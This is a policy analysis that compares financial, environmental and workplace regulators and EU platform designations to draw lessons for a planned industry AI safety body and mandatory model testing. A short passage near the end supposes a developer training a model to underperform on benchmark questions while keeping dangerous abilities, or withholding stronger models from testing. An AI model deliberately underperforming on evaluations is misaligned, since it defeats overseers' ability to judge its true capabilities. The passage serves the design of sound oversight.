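The law added far fewer members to the NASD than the trade discount had, since most brokers already belonged. It mainly covered the holdouts and stopped members from leaving. Stopping departures matters more for strict rules, because a self-regulator can ask more of firms that cannot resign and keep trading.

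### Enforcement and its failures

In 2024 FINRA expelled four firms and suspended four, according to its *Key Statistics*. It also barred 182 individuals from the industry and suspended 354. It ordered $75.6 million in fines and surrendered profits, plus $24 million in compensation for customers. From 2020 to 2024 it expelled 19 firms and barred about 1,100 people.

The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which counts cases differently, found that disciplinary actions fell by 22% in 2025, from 552 to 431. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that fines nevertheless rose from $59 million to $75 million. According to Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*, the increase came from a single $26 million fine against two Robinhood companies, and fines would otherwise have fallen by 15%. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory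 actions against broker-dealers* reports that the number of fines of $1 million or more dropped from 15 to 10. An analysis quoted in InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) describes "a significant reining-in" of enforcement, though fewer cases could also mean that brokers behaved better.

Executives of small firms have long complained that FINRA targets them because they lack the resources to fight back, according to the same InvestmentNews article. FINRA's *News Releases & Statements* reports that FINRA expelled a small firm, Reid & Rudiger, and barred its founders, but fined UBS Financial Services $20 million over its controls against money laundering. The offences may well have deserved different treatment, so the two cases do not prove bias. Still, any self-regulator would find it much harder to expel a company the size of UBS, because doing so would harm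 customers and markets.

An older weakness is that the NASD enforced some rules more readily than others. Hed-Hofmann found it effective at making brokers keep their promises to one another, which every member wanted, but reluctant to pursue members for improper selling to the public. Such cases were harder to prove and damaged the industry's reputation. In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD for failing to police dealers on its own Nasdaq market, who had kept trading costs high for investors. Academics had drawn attention to the pattern two years earlier, using public price data.

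Some brokers also offend repeatedly. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) studied FINRA's public records on American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but many soon found work at another firm in the industry. Anyone can look up these records for free, so a bad public record evidently does not drive away all customers and employers.

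FINRA's power to expel members has also faced a constitutional challenge. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a brokerage firm argued that a private body cannot put a company out of business without government review. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington found that this argument was likely to succeed and stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine through a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the decision. The ruling did not settle Alpine's broader challenges to FINRA's structure, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025. Under the original Maloney Act, an appeal automatically suspended the penalty, which would have avoided much of the problem, but Congress later removed that protection.

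If developers legally needed an AI body's approval to sell a model, the body would face the same objection. A voluntary label would be safer in court because a developer that lost it could stay in business, but that would also make losing it a much milder punishment.

### FINRA and the planned AI body compared

SAFA, the industry body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, would borrow FINRA's form without most of its powers.

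| Feature | FINRA | SAFA as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal monopoly | Most brokers must join a registered association, and FINRA is the only general one | None; developers could stay out or form a rival body |
| Power to expel | An expelled firm can no longer deal with the public off an exchange | Undecided; an expelled developer could still sell its models |
| Government supervisor | The SEC, which can overturn rules and penalties | None |
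| Members | Roughly 3,000 firms | Three founders, with wider membership undecided |

A prestige label could achieve some of what a legal monopoly does. It might attract developers that want to look careful and would pass the tests at little cost, but it could not keep a developer that would do better outside. It also could not prevent competing labels. FINRA does not face that problem, although the Maloney Act allowed any number of associations. The NASD was the only association to register until 2001, according to the SEC Historical Society, and the association that registered that year had a limited purpose.

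The founders would need a law to protect them if they instead copied the old trade exclusion, with members agreeing to refuse services such as Google's cloud computing to developers outside SAFA. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had made its members cut their direct telephone lines to outside dealers. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was an illegal group boycott unless securities law justified it. The NASD's exclusion rule was lawful because Congress had expressly allowed it, and SAFA has no such statute. A bank could still decide for itself to buy only from SAFA members, which would create similar pressure without an agreement among competitors.

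Prestige could replace the power to expel only to the extent that developers need the label. In the invented figures used earlier, losing the label would cost a developer $40 million, while losing the American market would cost it $500 million. Expulsion would also be harder for SAFA because it has so few members. Expelling one founder would remove a third of them, whereas FINRA can expel a few firms a year with little effect on its fee income. But the expulsion of Google or OpenAI would be front-page news, so it might embarrass the company more than expulsion embarrasses a small broker.

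No label could replace the government supervisor. SAFA could recruit respected directors whose reputations might make its label more valuable, but those directors could not intervene as the SEC can if the founders ignored them. The SEC can remove officers who fail to enforce the rules, and it hears appeals from members that think their competitors have treated them unfairly. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, some company representatives still hope for a relationship with the government later.

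Access to information raises a similar problem, because a developer that only wants a label can withdraw rather than answer uncomfortable questions. The Maloney Act gave the NASD access to its members' books and records. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* lists guaranteed access to models among the questions that Hassabis's proposal leaves open, along with conflicts of interest from industry funding.

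Small membership is the one feature that favours prestige. The NASD's reputation suffered because thousands of very different firms shared its name, whereas a label held by a handful of well-known developers could have a definite meaning. But a small group is worse at disciplining itself. The NASD's district committees could judge one broker among thousands of competitors, while panellists drawn from SAFA's founders would be judging one of their two main rivals.

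The SECO years suggest that prestige could be useful without a full copy of FINRA. Congress could require every frontier developer to accept testing, and let each choose between SAFA and a government tester such as CAISI. Recognition would then only have to make up the difference in cost between two kinds of supervision, which is much easier than persuading a developer to accept supervision at all. The government would have to pay for a tester that developers took seriously, and CAISI's present budget is too small for that.

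## Awards, publicity and inspections: evidence from American regulators

Regulators can confer recognition themselves rather than leave it to a private body such as SAFA. In the 1990s the EPA praised companies that promised to pollute less. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, certifies sites with good safety systems. It has also used bad publicity, issuing press releases about employers it fines. Because both agencies also inspect and penalise companies, their records allow some comparison between reputational incentives and coercion.

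### An invitation from the EPA

The EPA's 33/50 programme was named after its goals of cutting national releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. Each company chose its own target and deadline. The agency's final account, *33/50 Program* (1999), describes the main purpose as finding out whether voluntary partnerships could add to ordinary regulation and reduce pollution faster than rules alone. Companies that joined received a certificate, and those that missed their targets paid no penalty.

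The EPA wrote to the chief executives of parent companies, not to factory managers. It invited 5,000 companies in the spring and summer of 1991 and another 2,500 over the next three years. The roughly 500 companies with the largest releases got the first letters and the most follow-up, and 64% of them joined, compared with less than 14% of the smaller companies. Only seven of the 2,612 companies that the EPA never contacted joined. The uncontacted companies may have differed from the rest in other respects, but few companies seem to have wanted the certificate enough to ask for it.

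The 1,294 companies that eventually took part made up only 13% of those eligible but accounted for more than 60% of the 1988 releases.

The EPA could also inspect and fine the companies it was inviting, so a large polluter might have taken the letter as a hint about where regulators would look next, as well as praise. It is impossible to tell from the participation figures how far companies joined because of this worry and how far because they wanted recognition.

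### Whether the pledges changed anything

The EPA could measure the pledges of 779 companies against their 1988 releases, and 593 of those companies met or exceeded their pledges. Together, the 779 companies had pledged to cut releases by 370 million pounds, and by 1995 they had cut them by 507 million.

Counting from 1988 made these pledges easy to keep. The same companies had already cut their releases by 164 million pounds by 1990, before the EPA sent its first invitation in March 1991. That was 44% of the total cut they later pledged. The 186 companies that missed their targets had pledged to cut 54 million pounds and cut only 14 million, all of it before the programme began. Their releases rose by about 1% between 1990 and 1995, although they had received the same certificate as the other companies.

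Participants still reduced their releases more than other companies did between 1988 and 1995, by 64% compared with 40%. But yearly rates calculated from the EPA's totals show that participants were already reducing their releases much faster than non-participants before they were invited.

| Average yearly fall in releases of the 17 chemicals | 1988–90, before the programme | 1990–95, during it | 1995–96, after it |
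|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10.8% | 14.6% | 10.4% |
| Non-participants | 3.6% | 8.5% | 11.0% |

Both groups sped up once the programme started, but non-participants sped up slightly more, so the gap between them narrowed from about 7 percentage points a year to about 6. If joining had changed what companies did, the gap should have widened. These totals give no evidence that joining had an effect, much as with Responsible Care.

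There are two reasons not to conclude that the programme failed. Participants had already made large cuts by 1990, perhaps the cheapest ones, so keeping their lead may have been an achievement. The programme might also have influenced companies that never signed, since the EPA told thousands of them which 17 chemicals it was worried about. Releases of those chemicals fell by 15% between 1988 and 1990, about as much as releases of the other chemicals that companies had to report. Between 1990 and 1995 they fell by 47%, compared with 25% for the others.

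Releases of the targeted chemicals clearly fell, but part of the fall was due to law. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, was phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including some of the 17 on the list. Releases of one of these, the solvent 1,1,1-trichloroethane, fell by 88% between 1988 and 1995. The EPA reports that releases of the chemicals outside the phase-out fell by 50%, but that figure again includes the two years before the programme.

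Estimates of the programme's effect therefore depend heavily on the comparison a researcher chooses. The estimated benefit is large if the researcher starts in 1988, includes all 17 chemicals and compares participants with non-participants. It is smaller if the researcher starts in 1990, excludes the chemicals that companies had to stop using anyway, and accounts for how fast each company was already improving. The stricter comparison is the better guide to what the pledge itself achieved, because a company that has already planned a reduction can sign a pledge with little extra effort.

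### Star status for safe workplaces

OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, which began in 1982, are much more demanding than 33/50. They certify workplaces, whereas 33/50 collected pledges. To qualify, a workplace must have run a full safety system for at least a year, with committed managers, involved employees, hazard controls and training. Its injury and illness rates must be below its industry's average, and it must have had no wilful violations in the previous three years.

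Three to five OSHA staff usually spend about four days at a site before the agency admits it. They interview workers, check the injury records and walk through the buildings. Trained volunteers from other certified sites help with some of these reviews, much as visiting engineers do on INPO teams.

The highest level is Star status, which OSHA gives to sites it considers exemplary and able to control their own hazards. OSHA reviews these sites again every three to five years, and they can keep the status as long as they meet the requirements. Merit, a lower level, is for good sites that still need to improve, and it usually lasts three years.

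Certified sites are exempt from routine inspections, although OSHA still inspects after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint. This exemption is a club benefit, and it makes sense if certified sites really are safer, because inspectors can spend their time elsewhere. But it also removes one way OSHA might discover that a site has become less safe, so the label needs good checks of its own.

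### How well Star sites kept their standard

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined those checks in *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009). It reviewed the files of a representative sample of 184 sites and the records of every certified site where OSHA had reported a death between January 2003 and August 2008.

There were 30 such sites, with 32 deaths. OSHA's policy required its regional offices to review a site's safety system after a death and decide whether the site should stay in the programme. The programme files contained no record of any such review, so the auditors interviewed officials and read the separate inspection files. Five sites had withdrawn voluntarily, and OSHA had put another five on a one-year conditional status. It had let 17 carry on until their next scheduled review, and was still investigating the other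 three. One of the 17 had three separate fatal incidents in five years. Another kept its Star status after inspectors found ten violations connected with a death, seven of them serious.

The injury rates are stronger evidence that OSHA did not enforce its own standard than the deaths are. A death does not prove that a workplace has a bad safety system, and the 30 sites were a small share of a programme that had more than 2,000 by 2008. In 2007, 12% of certified sites had a three-year average injury rate above their industry's average, although low rates were a central requirement. One site reported a rate of 10.0 when its industry averaged 2.4. Another kept its Star status with a rate 7.5 points above its industry's average, after exceeding that average in each of the previous four years.

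OSHA could not fully trust the rates either. In almost 80% of the cases the auditors reviewed, regional staff had not obtained the approval they needed to see workers' medical records before a visit, so they could not properly verify the rates. Among sites where both rates were available, 35% had reported a different rate from the one OSHA noted on its visit. One site had reported a rate of zero, but OSHA found 1.7.

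Some employees told the auditors that managers used the programme's injury limits to press workers not to report injuries. This is a serious problem for any label based on self-reported accidents, because a site can keep its status by hiding them. An AI developer whose safety label depended on a low number of reported incidents would also be tempted to hide them. A label that rewarded complete reporting would avoid this problem, but the public would have to accept that a careful developer might report more incidents than a careless one.

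The programme had also grown quickly, from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008. OSHA gave each region a target for approving new sites, but it set no goals for the programme's effect on safety. Several regional administrators said they would struggle to expand further with the staff they had. In 2008 OSHA made the injury requirement easier to meet by letting a site compare itself with its industry's average in any one of the last three years. Coglianese and Nash thought government programmes must choose between high growth and high standards, and OSHA's experience fits their view.

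According to OSHA, participants' injury rates were on average about 50% below those of their industries, but this mainly reflects the requirement that sites have low rates to be admitted. The agency had never compared certified sites with similar ones outside the programme. It had paid the Gallup Organization for an evaluation, but only 34% of sites completed the questionnaire and nobody checked their answers. The GAO concluded that the results were unreliable, so it is unknown whether Star status made workplaces safer.

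OSHA largely accepted the criticism. The U.S. Department of Labor, which oversees OSHA, announced an evaluation of the programme, and in August 2009 OSHA's acting head ordered regional offices to make changes in *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs* (Barab, 2009).

### Press releases about fines

OSHA also began publicising bad employers more systematically in 2009. When a fine reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions, the regional office would send a press release to local news outlets and trade publications. Two of the ten regions had followed such a rule since 2002.

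Publicity of this kind can deter both the company in the news and others that want to avoid similar coverage. An early draft of Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2017) calls these effects "specific deterrence" and "general deterrence". Both are difficult to measure because agencies publicise the worst offenders, which differ from other companies in many ways.

OSHA's cut-off provides a way round the problem. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA was much more likely to announce the larger fine. Chance therefore largely determined which cases near the cut-off became news. OSHA did not publicise the rule, so employers had little reason to bargain for a fine just below the cut-off. Workplaces on either side were also similar in their past violations, earlier inspections and union presence.

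*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) uses this rule to see how other workplaces reacted. It mainly compares inspections of workplaces in the same sector and within 5 km of the one that OSHA had fined, during the three years after the fine. Inspectors normally found about 2.3 violations per visit, but 0.40 fewer when the original fine was just above the cutoff.

That figure understates the effect of a press release, because OSHA did not follow its rule strictly. According to the online appendix by Johnson, crossing the line raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. If the whole difference comes from those additional press releases, the effect of each one is

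0.40 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per inspection

or 73% of the usual 2.3. The calculation assumes that a slightly larger fine affects the neighbours only by making a press release more likely. This seems reasonable, since they would hardly notice a difference of a few hundred dollars in someone else's fine.

The 73% estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error running from about 0.4 fewer violations per inspection to more than the 2.3 that inspectors normally found. The effect is probably large, but its exact size is unknown. It also weakened with distance, to about 0.8 fewer violations within a 10 km radius and 0.7 within 50 km.

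Researchers see violations only where OSHA inspects, and many inspections follow accidents or complaints. If publicity made the most dangerous workplaces safer, they would have fewer accidents and drop out of the data, so the remaining inspections would no longer be comparable. Johnson therefore looked separately at inspections that OSHA scheduled in advance. Fines at these inspections were about 43% lower after a press release, close to the 45% for all inspections, although the estimate was less certain. The study also found fewer injuries, which an employer cannot reduce just by getting better at passing inspections.

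### One press release and 210 inspections

*Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) compares these results with other research, which found that a typical OSHA inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%. On these figures, a workplace improved about one and a half times as much after publicity about a neighbour's fine as it would have after its own inspection. In slides from 2022, Johnson estimates a smaller effect over a wider area, with workplaces within 50 km improving 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected each of them.

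Even that smaller effect adds up, because people at so many workplaces can read the same story. Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. This matters because OSHA has about 2,000 inspectors in a country with more than 8 million workplaces.

The evidence that publicity changes the behavior of the publicized employers themselves is weaker. Inspectors later found 1.4 fewer violations at workplaces with fines just above the threshold for publicity than at those just below it. But when Johnson excluded inspections that followed complaints, referrals or accidents, the difference fell to 0.6 and was no longer statistically significant. Because the sample was small, this result does not rule out an effect on the publicized employers.

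### Why employers cared

Bad publicity worked only where somebody could penalise the employer for it. A press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations per inspection at workplaces within 10 km where unions were relatively strong, but had no measurable effect where they were weak. The same difference appeared between states without "right-to-work" laws and states with them. These laws weaken unions by letting employees in unionised workplaces decline to pay fees.

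Johnson concludes that employers improved conditions to avoid costly reactions from their workers. Employees who hear about a dangerous plant nearby have a reason to ask about conditions in their own, and a union helps them insist on changes. Employers who seem concerned about their reputation may therefore be partly afraid of a dispute over pay, staffing or safety equipment.

Employers may have learned from the stories what OSHA was looking for, but this explains at most part of the change. If it were the whole explanation, they would have fixed mainly the kinds of violation for which OSHA had fined their neighbour. Those violations did fall by a larger proportion, but other violations fell by the same number.

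Press coverage also mattered. The effect was two to three times as large where the main newspaper was a small local one, which was more likely to run the story. The result might not be repeated everywhere, because unions and local newspapers have both been in decline.

Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators’ Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, used the same cut-off and found that whistleblower tips to OSHA rose by about 15% at nearby workplaces in the same industry. The increase was larger when the press release mentioned OSHA's whistleblowing programme, described misconduct that a whistleblower had reported, or received news coverage. An employer that read about a neighbour's fine therefore had some reason to expect that its own staff might report it to OSHA.

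AI developers have few unions, but many of their employees would be hard to replace and could easily find other work. They might use bad publicity as unionised workers did, by threatening to leave or going to the press. They would do so only if the news came from a source they trusted and they cared about the particular failure. Owning shares that gain value from a fast release could weaken their motive.

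### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

Press releases put pressure on companies that did not seek publicity. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, by contrast, studied companies that had committed themselves to self-regulation. They followed a sample of American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, and asked which of those that made this commitment went on to improve their practices and comply better with the law.

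Facilities were more likely to keep the commitment when regulators watched them closely, and when regulators also watched their competitors. The effect of watching competitors fits the joining condition, because a company loses less by spending money on compliance if its rivals have to do the same.

By contrast, facilities were less likely to follow through on commitments they had made under a specific threat of sanctions. A company that signs to end a threat has achieved its purpose once the regulator relaxes, while one that signs unprompted may have managers who believe in the work. Regulators also tend to threaten companies they already distrust, so some of the difference may come from the companies themselves.

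Short and Toffel separately found that facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. They conclude that self-regulation can make use of companies' better motives but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

This complicates using the threat of regulation to bring AI developers into a standards body. The export-control order of June 2026 and the talk of new laws seem to have made developers keener to join, but they may be less likely to keep promises made under that kind of pressure. Regular inspection of every developer, including those that had promised nothing, would be a better way to get developers to keep their promises. The evidence from polluting factories is only a rough guide to AI, since regulators knew how to measure factory emissions and had decades of practice at inspecting factories.

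### Why publicity cannot replace inspection

Despite the figure of 210 inspections, OSHA could not replace most of its inspectors with more press releases. Each release announced a fine that OSHA had the power to impose after an inspection, so without inspections it would soon have nothing to announce.

Simple arithmetic shows how the two depend on each other. Suppose that OSHA carries out *N* inspections, that a share *q* of them lead to a publicised fine, and that each press release is worth *k* further inspections. The total effect, measured in ordinary inspections, is

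*N* × (1 + *kq*)

If *k* is 210 and one inspection in a hundred leads to a press release (an invented share), then 1,000 inspections produce 10 press releases and have the effect of 3,100 inspections. Halving the inspections also halves the press releases, so the agency would lose the effect of 1,550 inspections while saving only 500. In this sense inspection and publicity are complements, since each makes the other more valuable.

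Publicity and inspections are also substitutes up to a point. With publicity, the agency could get the effect of 1,000 inspections from about 320. But *k* would probably soon fall below 210, because newspapers would lose interest in weekly stories about fines, and employers who noticed that OSHA rarely visited would worry less about being next.

Praise has a different weakness, which is that employers must choose to apply for Star status, while OSHA can name them in a press release without their consent. The evidence that public shame changed conduct is also much stronger than the evidence for praise, partly because OSHA's cut-off for issuing press releases happened to create a good natural experiment. Nobody has comparable evidence for Star status, so praise may have effects that the available records are too poor to detect.

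Both kinds of recognition relied on legal powers. The EPA knew which companies had missed their 33/50 targets because the law required factories to report their releases, and OSHA could inspect a Star site after a death without its managers' consent. SAFA, as planned in September 2026, would have had no such powers, so a developer that expected bad publicity could refuse to be tested.

Publicity would also replace far fewer inspections in AI. One press release could influence hundreds of workplaces near the one OSHA had fined, but if there were five frontier developers, a report about one could influence only the other four. Even if each of them improved one and a half times as much as it would after an inspection, the report would have about the same effect as six inspections. With so few developers, a regulator could inspect them all.

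## Designations that companies fight: large financial firms and very large online platforms

A company can challenge a designation in court, whereas an employer could not refuse an OSHA press release. MetLife, Zalando and Amazon all sued after regulators designated them as large enough to endanger the public. The designations confirmed that they were among the biggest companies in their fields, but also brought duties that smaller rivals did not have.

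### Financial firms after the 2008 crisis

The near-collapse of the insurer AIG in 2008 showed that a non-bank could threaten the financial system. Two years later, the Dodd-Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of American regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. FSOC can designate a non-bank if "material financial distress" at the company, or the nature and scale of its business, could threaten the country's financial stability. Two thirds of the voting members must agree, including the Treasury Secretary. Designated companies are usually called systemically important financial institutions, or SIFIs.

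Once the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) designates a financial company, the Federal Reserve supervises it like a large bank. The company's duties include heightened reporting, stress tests and stricter prudential standards, according to Business Insurance (2016). FSOC designated AIG, GE Capital, Prudential Financial and MetLife, and according to the law firm Paul Weiss, only MetLife sued over its designation.

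MetLife claimed that FSOC had relied on "unsupported guesswork" and fixated on the company's size. Judge Rosemary Collyer (2016), in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, cancelled the designation on two grounds. First, FSOC had departed from its own published guidance, which said it would assess how vulnerable a company was to distress and whether that distress could seriously damage the economy. Instead, it assumed MetLife's distress and did not estimate the resulting losses. Second, it had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. According to the law firm Dechert's summary, the judge reasoned that a regulator that ignores costs can't know whether a designation does more harm than good.

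Simpson Thacher's *MetLife Wins Court Ruling Removing FSOC’s “Too-Big-to-Fail” Designation* (2016) notes that the judge considered MetLife eligible for designation but objected to how FSOC had designated it. She did not find the company harmless. The government appealed but settled in January 2018, according to Wikipedia's *MetLife Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, so no higher court decided whether she was right.

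GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, got rid of its label by shrinking. FSOC designated it in 2013, and in 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of the business. FSOC released it in June 2016, after it had cut its assets by more than half, reduced its dependence on short-term borrowing and given up its American deposit-taking banks. The label was probably only one reason for the sale, because General Electric also wanted to return to manufacturing. Still, the sale made GE Capital less dangerous to the financial system, whereas MetLife's court victory did not change its business.

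### Very large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act leaves much less to a regulator's judgement. The European Commission can designate a service as a very large online platform or search engine once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population.

*Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) summarises the extra duties of a designated service. The service must assess and reduce the risks it creates for elections, public security, minors and human rights, and pay for independent audits. It must give researchers access to data, publish an archive of its advertisements and offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling users. It also pays the Commission an annual supervision fee. Breaches can lead to fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

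The Commission had designated 28 services by the end of August 2026, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* (2026). Peers names seven that have gone to court: Amazon, Zalando, Google Shopping and four pornography sites. The companies behind the others may have accepted the label because they didn't mind it, or because they expected to lose.

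Zalando, a German fashion retailer, sells its own stock alongside goods from outside sellers. It argued that only the outside sellers' business made it a platform, and estimated from their share of sales that this business had about 30 million users. The Commission counted everyone who used the site, more than 83 million people. Zalando's chief executive, Robert Gentz, complained of "unequal treatment", saying the Commission had counted his company's visitors but other companies' users (quoted by Pinsent Masons).

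In September 2025, the EU's General Court upheld Zalando's designation as a very large online platform, though it agreed that the company's own sales did not make it a platform. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025), some products had a single page that looked the same whoever was selling them, and Zalando could not show which visitors had seen outside sellers' information. The Commission could therefore count all visitors toward the designation. The court added that a marketplace of this size could expose a large part of the population to dangerous or illegal goods.

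Zalando appealed in November 2025. It claims, as one of six grounds, that the court reversed the burden of proof, according to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026). The appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

Amazon challenged the law itself, arguing that the threshold and the duties violated fundamental rights, including its freedom to conduct a business and its right to property. Outside court, it said that its store creates no systemic risk because it sells goods and does not spread opinions (eucrim's *GC*). The Court of Justice of the European Union's *DSA* (2025) records that the General Court accepted that the duties could be expensive and interfered with Amazon's freedom, but dismissed the case in November 2025 because the interference was justified. The court found that lawmakers had broad discretion and had made no obvious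 error in thinking that marketplaces with more than 45 million users could harm society.

Amazon has appealed. The Commission won but has also appealed, because it thinks the judges should not have let Amazon challenge the law in this way, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026). Peers lists no decision on either appeal as of 18 October 2026.

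TikTok is fighting a different EU label, "gatekeeper", which brings duties under competition rules called the Digital Markets Act. It lost in the General Court in 2024. In October 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court recommended rejecting TikTok's appeal, and the judges follow such advice in about four cases out of five (The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*).

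### Advantages of being designated

A label can also help a company. If investors expect a government to rescue a bank because it is too important to fail, they lend to it at lower interest rates. The GAO tested this in 2014 by comparing the borrowing costs of large and small American banks from 2006 to 2013, using 42 statistical models. All 42 showed that large banks borrowed more cheaply in 2008 and 2009. For 2011 to 2013, more than half showed the opposite.

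The evidence for cheaper funding is therefore strong for the crisis and weak for the period afterwards. It also concerns size more than designation, because large banks benefited before any law had labelled them. Nobody has shown that designation made borrowing cheaper for the four non-banks, and the conduct of MetLife and GE Capital suggests that any benefit was smaller than the cost of the duties.

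Some labels carry legal advantages. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine in August 2026. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, points out that the platform label would have given OpenAI a liability shield. The search engine label may still be useful to OpenAI under another law, the Digital Markets Act. In July the Commission decided that chatbots with search functions could qualify for access to Google's search data if they met that act's definition of a search engine, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026). OpenAI would find it awkward to claim that data while denying that ChatGPT was a search engine. These are club benefits, which would be just as valuable if nobody admired the label.

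### Duties weighed against what the label tells people

A company's reaction depends mainly on how burdensome the duties are compared with what customers and investors learn from the label. Shoppers already knew that Amazon was enormous, so the EU's label gave them no new reason to buy from it. The label may have hurt Amazon slightly by associating it with "systemic risk", a charge that both Amazon and Zalando publicly rejected. "Frontier Lab" is a much more flattering name, and developers would probably resist the same duties harder under a name like the EU AI Act's term for models "with systemic risk".

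In the terms of the joining condition, a designated company gains *R*, the value of recognition, and pays *C* + *D*, the costs of compliance and delay. If it has a chance *w* of winning in court and a lawsuit costs *L*, it has a financial reason to sue when

*w* × (*C* + *D* − *R*) > *L*

The earlier invented figures show how developers' reactions to a "Frontier Lab" label could change between the voluntary and mandatory stages of Hassabis's plan. Recognition was worth $40 million, and meeting the standard cost a careful developer $30 million and a careless one $90 million. Suppose the label is worth only $5 million to a developer everyone already knows. The table leaves out club benefits and assumes developers refuse voluntary reviews, since they would get the label anyway.

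| Developer | Gain from the label, voluntary review ($ million) | Gain from the label, mandatory approval ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Careful and little known | +40 | +10 |
| Careful and famous | +5 | −25 |
| Careless and little known | +40 | −50 |

At the voluntary stage, every developer wants the label, so disputes would come from those that narrowly missed it. Once the label means a model must pass a check before release, only the careful, little-known developer still wants it. The careless developer would pay up to $50 million to avoid the label, so with a 20% chance of winning in court, it would sue if the case cost less than $10 million.

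A developer that expected to struggle with the mandatory test would also have reason to oppose its designation while the label still carried no duties. Arguments about the benchmarks could therefore begin well before the benchmarks had legal consequences.

### Holding back or splitting a model

A developer could avoid the label by releasing a weaker model. In the example, the careless developer earns $500 million in the American market, so this would be worthwhile only if the weaker model reduced those sales by less than a tenth. A company that sells its model as the best available would probably lose far more than that, but one whose model had barely crossed the threshold might lose almost nothing.

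If the released model really were weaker, the public would be safer, much as it was when GE Capital shrank. But the developer could keep the stronger model for its own use without facing Hassabis's test, which applies only to models deployed in the American market. It could also train a model to do badly on the benchmark questions without removing its dangerous abilities. Secret tests would make this harder, though a developer could still train a model to do badly on a whole subject.

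A developer could also avoid designation by waiting, because the thresholds are supposed to rise. Hassabis suggests updating the evaluations "perhaps quarterly to start". If the thresholds rose as often, a developer slightly behind the leaders could postpone a release by a few months, until its model no longer counted as frontier. The delay would be longer than a 30-day review, but the developer would not have to fix any faults.

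Splitting a product to avoid designation has worked badly in Europe so far. The court accepted Zalando's argument that its own retail sales did not make it a platform, but upheld its designation because Zalando could not show which visitors had seen only those goods. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that ChatGPT's designation rests on its search function. OpenAI reported about 159 million monthly users of that function in the EU, more than three times the threshold, so search would still qualify for designation even if OpenAI cleanly separated it from the rest of ChatGPT.

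An AI developer could split its work differently, by selling one model for biology and another for programming, each too narrow to reach a threshold based on overall ability. It could also submit a model without the tools that let it search, run code and work for hours, and sell those tools separately. Because models below the thresholds are exempt, the standards body would have to test any combination of products a customer could assemble. The body could follow the Zalando ruling and assume that products sold together count as one unless the developer proves otherwise. Zalando's appeal may show whether European law allows that presumption.

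### Contesting the benchmark

Even a simple count of users has caused disputes. Stripchat, a pornography site, reported about 31 million monthly users in 2023, after removing duplicate visits and then subtracting another 49% for people who looked at one page and left. The Commission replied that the first step had already excluded most of those people, and used a figure of about 62 million.

Stripchat later recalculated its user count as 37 million, which would have put it below the threshold. But in October 2026 the General Court ruled that the Commission had to consider only the data it had when it made its decision, according to Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026). The court also accepted that the Commission had never published an official method for counting users. Stripchat had continued the case even after the Commission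 dropped its designation.

A score on an AI benchmark would be easier to dispute than a user count, because it can depend on the instructions, tools and computing time that testers give the model. The standards body could reduce disputes by publishing its testing conditions, even if it kept the questions secret. It would also have to explain changes to its benchmarks. MetLife won partly because FSOC had abandoned its own definitions without saying so, and a body that revised its tests every few months would have many chances to make the same mistake. As a private organisation, it might not have to follow the same rules as FSOC, but once its tests decided who could sell in the United States, courts would probably expect similar care.

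The most useful protection against lawsuits may be a rule that duties continue while a case is heard. Amazon won a temporary order that delayed its duty to publish information about advertisers, but the EU's highest court overturned the order. Zalando sued in June 2023 and still had no final ruling more than three years later. If a developer could suspend its duties for that long, it could sell a model without approval until the model was obsolete, even if it eventually lost the case.

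## Public pledges and published safety grades for AI companies

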